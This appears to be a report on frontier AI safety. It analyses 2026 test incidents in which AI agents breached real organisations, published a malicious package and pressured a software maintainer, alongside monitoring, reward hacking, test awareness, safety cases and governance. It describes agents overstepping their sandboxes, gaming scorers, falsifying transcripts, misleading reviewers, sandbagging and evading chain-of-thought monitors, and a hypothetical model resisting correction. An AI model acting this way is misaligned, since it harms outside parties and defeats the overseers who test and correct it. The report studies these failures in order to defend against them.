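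The models also responded differently to real targets. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real, while an internal research model stopped. In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems within an hour. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

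The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

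The agents broke through OpenAI's barrier. Anthropic mistakenly believed it had one in place. AISI's sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran, kept them out of AISI's other systems throughout, but AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access.

All three incidents happened in tests with safeguards removed. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They are right that these tests do not show how often a customer's agent would misbehave. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and instructions used in its products.

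The comparison with test pilots is limited, because they keep prototypes away from towns, whereas these tests reached other people's computers. OpenAI also acknowledges that research work often runs without the safeguards that protect its products. The conditions that the sceptics regard as artificial can therefore be part of a developer's ordinary work on its newest models.

### Capability tests

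A capability test measures the most a model can do, so testers remove its filters and let it work for a long time. In ExploitGym, the score is the share of tasks the model solves. A low score is reassuring, and the model passes if it stays below the level at which the developer's framework calls for stricter safeguards.

That reassurance depends on a high score being possible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym had said that some might be impossible. If all 198 are, even a perfect model would score only 78% and could not cross a threshold of 80%.

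High scores can also mislead, because an agent that finds the answers scores as well as one that does the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They kept working because they expected the scorer to check their method as well as their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

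In a sound capability test, therefore, someone should already have solved each task by the intended route, and the scorer should check the route as well as the answer. These conditions affect safety as well as accuracy, because 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the exercise within its rules. AISI is adding checks for this, although some of its agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and more capable models may not.

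### Isolation and permissions

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began putting two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. It designed them assuming that an agent might already control a machine inside. Tests of isolation should assume the same, because an agent that has taken over part of the system may be able to get past barriers that would otherwise stop it.

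The barrier also has to separate the agents from each other. An engineer can test this by putting a marked file in one run and checking whether any other run can read it. OpenAI's environment would have failed that test, since agents were leaving notes for one another as early as May.

Anthropic's failure would have been easier to prevent. A short program could try to contact an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it received a reply. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not isolate it. If the statement is false, it can make a real company's computers look like part of the exercise.

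Permissions limit what an agent can do in the systems that isolation lets it reach. The governing principle, which Bengio and colleagues call least privilege, is that an agent gets only the permissions its current task needs, so its permissions change with the task. Engineers test this by listing everything the agent can do, comparing the list with what the task requires, and checking that the system refuses anything the task doesn't require.

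AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Access to a list of approved download sites would probably have been enough, and would have made it much harder for the agents to contact strangers. At OpenAI, many research runs shared one login to an internal service. Shared logins make it hard to tell which agent did what, so Bengio and colleagues recommend a unique, verifiable identity for each agent.

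Some systems require a person to approve risky actions. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Counting approvals is therefore a poor measure of oversight. A better one is to mix forbidden requests in with the genuine ones and count how many the reviewer rejects.

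### Monitoring

A monitoring system can fail by not covering the right runs, missing violations, raising too many false alarms or raising the alarm too late. OpenAI's main failure in July was that it did not monitor these evaluations. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

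OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them after studying this incident. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the designers had never seen.

The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the network. AISI was not tracking the agents' actions in real time, and it accepts that a purpose-built monitor might have let it step in earlier.

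False alarms seriously limit a monitor's usefulness when real violations are rare. Suppose a monitor catches every violation but flags one ordinary run in 1,000. Over Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms and six real ones, so roughly 96% of its alerts would be wrong. Staff would soon learn to dismiss them. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but might miss some of the six violations, so a specification has to set a limit for each kind of error.

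Monitors also need records that the agent cannot change. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. Both could be true if the agents altered one record and the monitors read another, but the outside investigators did not verify OpenAI's claim. An engineer can test whether an agent could change a record by trying to alter it with only the agent's permissions, then comparing the result with a copy stored elsewhere.

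### Protection of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A lone criminal and a foreign intelligence service pose very different threats, so the specification has to state the skill, budget and time of the attacker the defences should stop. If a team hired to test the defences fails to steal the weights, the developer learns only that similarly capable attackers would probably fail.

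In OpenAI's account of the July incident, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached secrets stored in the cloud. Someone trying to steal model weights would look for this kind of access, though the account does not describe any theft of weights. OpenAI responded by moving the research model's weights into restricted storage and removing the available copies from their original locations.

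By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 29 July the company shut down one more version, which it had since found. OpenAI mentions this only in passing, but it suggests that an auditor testing weight security should begin by choosing a model, asking for a list of every copy, and searching the company's storage for copies missing from the list.

### Incident response

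OpenAI had warnings long before it stopped the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. The security team made repairs and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

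Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of missed chances, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because people and software had already noticed the problem. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant.

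OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and wrote a stricter rule for future alerts. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The burden of proof is then on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened on 27 June.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, but the agents had already been active for three days. Anthropic took longer to act. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incidents to April, and the company suspended its cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations, two of which had not noticed anything.

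Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. For example, shutting down Mythos 5 would not have removed its package from the 15 systems that had downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues therefore include reversal in their definition of interruptibility, and they describe proposals for grouping an agent's actions so that an operator can undo them together. If an action cannot be reversed, the specification should require approval before the agent takes it.

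A good response also includes finding the cause before restarting. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In July, OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after opening a security incident, before it understood how the agents had been communicating.

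### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that every run has the same probability *p* of failing and that no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a test with no failures would occur less than about one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that.

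If all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3/122, or about 2.5%. A system with that failure rate would fail about 25,000 times in a million runs.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 |
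| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The other five models had no such incidents, but they shared only 44 runs, so the upper bound on their rate is about 7% as a group and higher for each model alone. These results are enough to distinguish Mythos 5 from the other models in these conditions, but the samples are too small to establish that the other five are safer than Sol.

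Anthropic's review found problems at a much lower rate, six in 141,006 runs, or about 43 per million. A random sample of 122 of those runs would have had a better than 99% chance of containing no problems. A 95% chance of catching at least one would require a sample of about 70,000.

The formula is too optimistic when runs influence each other. One agent in AISI's exercise left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. At OpenAI, a discovery by one agent could spread to hundreds. If a hundred agents all depend on the same discovery, they are closer to one trial than to a hundred. The bound also covers only runs like those in the test, so a clean record on one hacking exercise provides little evidence about a different job or a new model.

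Testing works well for failures that are frequent and recoverable. If an office agent misfiles 2% of invoices, a test on 1,000 invoices will produce about 20 errors. Engineers can study the errors, fix the cause and test again, and the office can refile the invoices.

Suppose an agent leaks a model's weights once in 100,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would show no leak 99% of the time, so the first leak would probably happen in real use. The developer could learn from it but could not recover the weights. The more serious and lasting the harm, the lower the acceptable failure rate, and the more runs without a failure a developer needs as evidence that the agent meets it. Nobody can safely allow such serious failures to happen in a realistic test, either.

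Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing safeguards separately. If a barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in 100, both will fail together once in 100,000 attempts, provided the failures are unrelated. Supporting those rates would take about 3,000 trials of the barrier and 300 of the monitor without a failure, compared with 300,000 trials of the whole system. Testers can also act as a hostile agent in every trial instead of waiting for a rare event.

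This approach has two weaknesses. Testers can only try the attacks they think of, and Bengio and colleagues cite US government work showing that defences that withstand known attacks can still fail against new ones. Separate safeguards may also fail for the same reason. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents away from the internet and from each other, but one shared service gave them a way around both barriers.

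## Long-term engineering, and which current safeguards will still work

Engineers using today's safeguards can usually tell a good result from a bad one and try again after a failure. Safeguards for advanced AI may have to work without either advantage.

Suppose a company asks an advanced AI to write the training code for its successor. The code is a million lines long and relies on ideas that no engineer at the company understands. It passes every test the engineers can devise, and a second AI reports no problems. If the successor resists correction, the company may find out only after the successor has copied itself elsewhere. Passing more tests would not rule this out, because no safe test can include a real takeover.

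Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), attribute the problem to the kind of judgement involved. They call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it does not. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. But alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much evidence a good score on an honesty test provides about a much stronger system.

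### Helping people supervise stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the term for methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. In debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If one claims that a long proof is valid, the other attacks the step it rates as weakest. The first system defends that step by breaking it into smaller ones, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check, such as a single line of arithmetic. Training rewards the winner. The method assumes that an equally capable opponent can find and expose the flaw in any false claim, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

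Debate suits a chain of deductions, because one faulty step is enough to defeat the argument. But the case that an AI system is safe usually combines many uncertain findings. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgements on which experts disagree, and the findings may all be wrong for the same reason. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

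Some invented numbers show how much a shared theory can matter. Suppose people initially put the chance of scheming at 20%. A model that is not scheming passes all ten studies, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If *q* is the probability that a scheming model passes all ten, Bayes' rule gives:

P(scheming | ten passes) = 0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8)

If the studies are independent, *q* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass every study, *q* rises to about 0.1 and the chance of scheming to about 1 in 40. That is a hundred times higher, even if every study reports its own result correctly. Bowkis and colleagues find that existing oversight methods do not handle this kind of correlation satisfactorily.

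Researchers could also train a system on tasks that people can check and rely on its good conduct carrying over to tasks they can't, but it is hard to confirm that it has. One partial test is to have non-experts supervise an AI on questions that experts can answer, then compare the results with the experts' answers. An oversight method that fails this test is unlikely to work on advanced AI, and even one that passes may fail when no expert knows the answer.

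### Reading a model's internal computation

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to determine what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. A complete account would let people check a system's goals without relying on its own descriptions of them. Researchers have explained parts of models in this way, but not a whole frontier model.

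A more modest tool, the activation probe, is already in use. To build one, researchers record a model's activations during examples of good and bad behaviour, then train a small classifier to tell them apart. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes probes as the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also further reviews a random 5% of the activity the probes clear, which lets it estimate how much they miss. For its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal coding, it skips the probes and sends everything to an AI reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing used for the activity it covers.

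Probes depend on labelled examples. Researchers can label deception in current models because they often catch it, but they can't label deception by a system that people cannot catch. Training a model until the probe stops raising alarms could make matters worse, because the model might keep deceiving in a form the probe doesn't recognise.

### Proof-based designs

Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proposed relying on mathematical guarantees instead of tests alone. Their approach needs a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is correct.

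An AI that controls the gates of a dam is a simple case. The world model covers rainfall, river flow and how fast the gates move. The specification requires the yearly chance of water going over the top to stay below one in a million. The AI may write a control program too intricate for any engineer to follow, but it has to supply a proof that the program meets the specification. A small, well-tested piece of software checks the proof line by line. Since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, the engineers don't have to match the AI's ability or trust its motives.

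They do have to trust the world model. If it leaves out the night operator, who can open the gates by hand, the AI could persuade her to open them, which would flood the town below even though the proof was valid. Engineers can specify a safe water level, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "does not help to overthrow a government", or how to build a world model that predicts how people will respond to a persuasive message.

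Proof is therefore more promising for parts of a safety system than for a general-purpose AI as a whole. Researchers have already verified real software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel. A sandbox built on verified software would keep much of its value against a stronger attacker, provided the hardware behaved as the proof assumed.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to AI development, so a developer should also be able to explain why its system is safe enough to train. This matters because the Hugging Face hack happened during testing.

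On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anyone building a safety case on them would have to argue that training does not teach the model to misbehave, that the model cannot escape if it misbehaves anyway, and that someone would notice and stop the run in time.

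To support the claim about training, OpenAI recommends cleaning up tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and penalising attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they stop. Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. If graders marked a model down for writing "I will cheat", it might learn to cheat without writing it.

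For containment, developers should let versions of the model from the current training run attack the sandbox, subject to a safety analysis, and fix any weaknesses the attacks expose. For monitoring, they should store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them and use alerts that automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and thought that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI models develop unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability. The guidelines do not cover a model's use inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's own staff assess whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI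 Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously attack its containment. A model that deliberately attacked badly would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. Anthropic considered a related problem in 2024, when it sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. For such a model, a failed attack is evidence that the sandbox is secure only if the developer can show that the model tried. The developer could check by planting a known gap in the sandbox and seeing whether the model reports it.

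### Automated alignment research

If people cannot do the necessary research quickly enough, AI systems might do it for them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception under pressure, agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document.

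For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and try again.

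The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that the method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely. Any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities failed.

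For all ten faults, the top method outperformed the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which suggests that a single measure is a poor target even for a well-understood fault. The methods were also far from fully fixing the faults. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, agents with the full set of tools closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

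Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours for each. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the human researchers could not see a result and revise their ideas. The practical advantage may be price, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

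A smaller experiment came closer to the long-term problem, because the model doing the research was slightly less capable than the one it was meant to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only the ten chosen faults.

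Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The monitors found no cheating in the methods reported as successes. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed and reviewed the methods, so any cheating that this model fails to recognize could have gone uncounted.

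All ten faults already had benchmarks, so this work was unusually well defined. Bowkis and colleagues address research that has no reliable benchmark. Training agents to win human approval tends to leave in place the errors that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already misrepresent difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A company that automated its safety research could become confident in a wrong answer, even if none of its agents intended to deceive it.

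### Which current safeguards carry over

Carry-over is the share of a short-term measure's value that remains when systems become much more capable. It depends mainly on whether the assumption behind the measure stays true. The last column gives estimates, since nobody has tested these safeguards on advanced AI.

| Current safeguard | What it assumes | Does the assumption survive? |
|---|---|---|
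| **Tests of behaviour** | The model acts the same in a test as in use | Already in doubt |
| **Tests of capability** | The model tries its best | In doubt once a model can underperform undetected |
| **Reading the chain of thought** | The reasoning that matters appears in readable text | Weakening, and a change of design could end it |
| **Activation probes** | Known warning signs look similar in new models | Unknown |
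| **Human approval of actions** | The reviewer understands what the action will do | No, for work that people cannot judge |
| **Isolation** | The system cannot find a gap or persuade someone to open one | Partly, while the system can be useful without outside access |
| **Limits on permissions** | People can tell which permissions a task needs | Partly, and best for narrow tasks |
| **Weight security** | Defences are stronger than the attacker, and the defenders are trustworthy | Largely, if the defences keep improving |
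| **Incident response** | Staff notice in time, and stopping the system limits the damage | Only for harm that develops slowly enough to stop |
| **Incident reporting** | Someone detects the incident and survives to report it | Largely, except for a first failure that is final |

Weight security carries over well because much of it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. An engineer can count the copies of a model, encrypt them and restrict who can read them. Stronger AI will help attackers as well as defenders, so the required standard will rise, but an inventory and a habit of restricting access will still be useful. Incident reporting also carries over, because officials who receive reports about today's agents build up contacts and records that will be useful with later agents.

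Automation could undo part of this advantage. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its models to perform most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a model guards the weights or selects which alerts people see, weight security and incident reporting also depend on that model's honesty.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for research on several of the weaker assumptions in the table. Its priorities for preventing loss of control include evaluations that still work when a model can recognise them, model reasoning that stays honest and readable, and ways to verify the AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It also calls for clear red lines on abilities that could undermine human control, and for AI systems that do not act on their own to serve as guardrails for agents that do. These are research goals, so a regulator cannot yet require a developer to meet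 them.

### When a model recognises a test

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about explicit rules against covert behaviour, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. In one experimental reinforcement-learning run, these remarks became more common as training continued.

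The researchers also found that awareness of being tested made models behave covertly less often. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore reflect good behaviour under observation. The rise in awareness during training was measured in only one run, so it gives no general rate for other models. It could also understate the problem, because it counted only what the model wrote, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

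The Singapore Consensus gives a later example. Apollo found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Testers can respond by removing clues and building tests from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. This simulation should be harder to recognise as a test than an invented story about a suspicious company, although a capable model might still notice that its actions had no real consequences.

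### When reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI released Astra in September and warned that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was "significantly lower" across most lengths of output. In ordinary tests, where nobody told the model to hide anything, its chain of thought was less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour.

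OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade the monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Astra also had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought; the trade news site Forkast reports scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol.

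These tests show what Astra can do when told to, but not that it hides things on its own initiative. OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's alignment tests also suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In the simulation based on coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, some of the fall could reflect weaker detection.

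The decline may continue because of how developers design their models. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. This allows more of the reasoning to happen in activations and less in text. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called reading a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard.

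Chain-of-thought monitoring is therefore very useful now, but it is uncertain whether it will still work in the long term. It relies on models' reasoning being readable, which, unlike most of the other assumptions in the table, is partly a design choice. Developers could keep the reasoning readable if they accepted somewhat less capable models.

### Can safety improve step by step?

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, giving models wider access in stages and learning from each stage. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and restored limited access.

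OpenAI published that account on 20 July, a week after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so learning from one failure had not prevented a larger one. Two events in September were more favourable. In the first, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the improved monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a fairer test of the monitors than a replay of the July attack. In the second, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception than in its predecessor.

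Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this process can continue up to systems more capable than people. Physics recovered from wrong ideas such as the luminiferous aether because experiments could expose them without disaster. In alignment, an error may stay hidden until someone has deployed a dangerous system. Researchers can reliably test their methods only on systems less capable than people, and misbehaviour in those systems is often easy to catch. Good behaviour when little is at stake is some evidence that a system is safe, but a system waiting for a chance to cause harm would behave the same way.

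Supporters of the gradual approach can reply that developers don't have to take one huge step. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence about one should largely apply to the next, and each can help to check its successor. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is a modest example. But small risks add up over many steps. If each handover has an independent 2% chance of introducing a hidden flaw, the chance of at least one flaw over twenty handovers is about one in three. Developers also can't count on the steps staying small. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". If it began, AI could advance faster than people could understand or supervise it.

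Developers can also test parts of the decisive case in advance. OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and researchers can train a model to have a hidden aim and then check whether their methods reveal it. These exercises can show that a safeguard is inadequate, as the Astra results did, but they are less useful for establishing that one is adequate, because a system with its own reasons to hide might use a method that nobody thought to ask for.

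Step-by-step improvement therefore depends on keeping the steps small and on people still being able to see when something has gone wrong.

OpenAI has now accepted part of this argument. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The test for passing the first limit centres on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI thinks people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. In a separate essay urging "extreme caution", OpenAI said it would keep looking for technical solutions, but that broader interventions were also necessary.

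## Long-term governance: halts, pacing, international agreements and resilience

When engineers cannot show that a system would be safe, someone still has to decide whether to build it. A company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, and a country may too. Most plans for governing advanced AI are therefore meant to bind several companies or governments at once. Their supporters disagree about whether to stop development, slow it down, outpace rivals, or let development continue while society prepares for accidents.

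### MIRI's four scenarios

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in every strategically important activity. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's governance team describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rate each for the risk that people lose control of AI, that criminals or terrorists misuse it, that great powers go to war over it, and that a harmful regime becomes permanent ("lock-in").

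| Scenario | Mechanism | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project** | The US government races to build superintelligence and uses its lead to control AI elsewhere | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch** | Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
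| **Threat of Sabotage** | Great powers threaten to disrupt each other's dangerous projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The low ratings in the first row appear to assume that the halt holds, since they list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately.

Supporters of a national project want the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Barnett and Scher drew this scenario partly from earlier writing by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. For the project to succeed, the US has to keep a large lead, avoid sabotage or war, stop others from getting the technology, control AI systems while they rapidly improve themselves, and turn its lead into stable control over other countries. If each of these five conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 17%.

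Light-touch government is closest to how AI is governed now. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because governments will want more control once AI determines who wins military conflicts. While it lasts, Barnett and Scher expect foreign powers to steal models and developers to release very capable ones openly. They question some people's hope that defensive technology will keep up, because a biological weapon looks much easier to make than to defend against.

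The sabotage scenario depends on developers protecting their models well enough to keep out terrorists, but not so well that a rival government can't see their progress and interrupt it. A company that greatly improved the security of its model weights could upset that balance, because a rival government might attack before it lost the chance.

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt because they think alignment research may take decades, and the other three scenarios do not reliably provide that time. They accept that governments do not yet want a halt, so they mainly ask for an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI if governments later decide to. Governments would use it first to deal with any emergency, such as a system that had escaped its developer, then for a pause of months or years, and then for a moratorium that could last decades. The US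 could pause first and negotiate while it was ahead if American companies had a long lead, but with a short lead it would need China to pause at the same time.

Governments have banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but these are modest precedents for halting AI, which is likely to be far more profitable than either right up to the point where it has to stop. Someone would also have to operate the Off Switch, and an authority able to close any data centre could use that power against political opponents. Barnett and Scher propose a treaty with joint enforcement and the same duties for every member, which would help, though they still give lock-in a medium rating in their table. They also call the halt an incomplete strategy because it leaves open how development would resume.

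### What an agreement would have to measure

A halt needs a rule that inspectors can check. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), bases its rule on the number of computing operations used in training. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the treaty would ban every new model large enough to fall under those laws.

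Chips are the obvious thing to monitor. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them, inspectors can count them, and few companies can make them. The number of operations in a training run follows from a simple product:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

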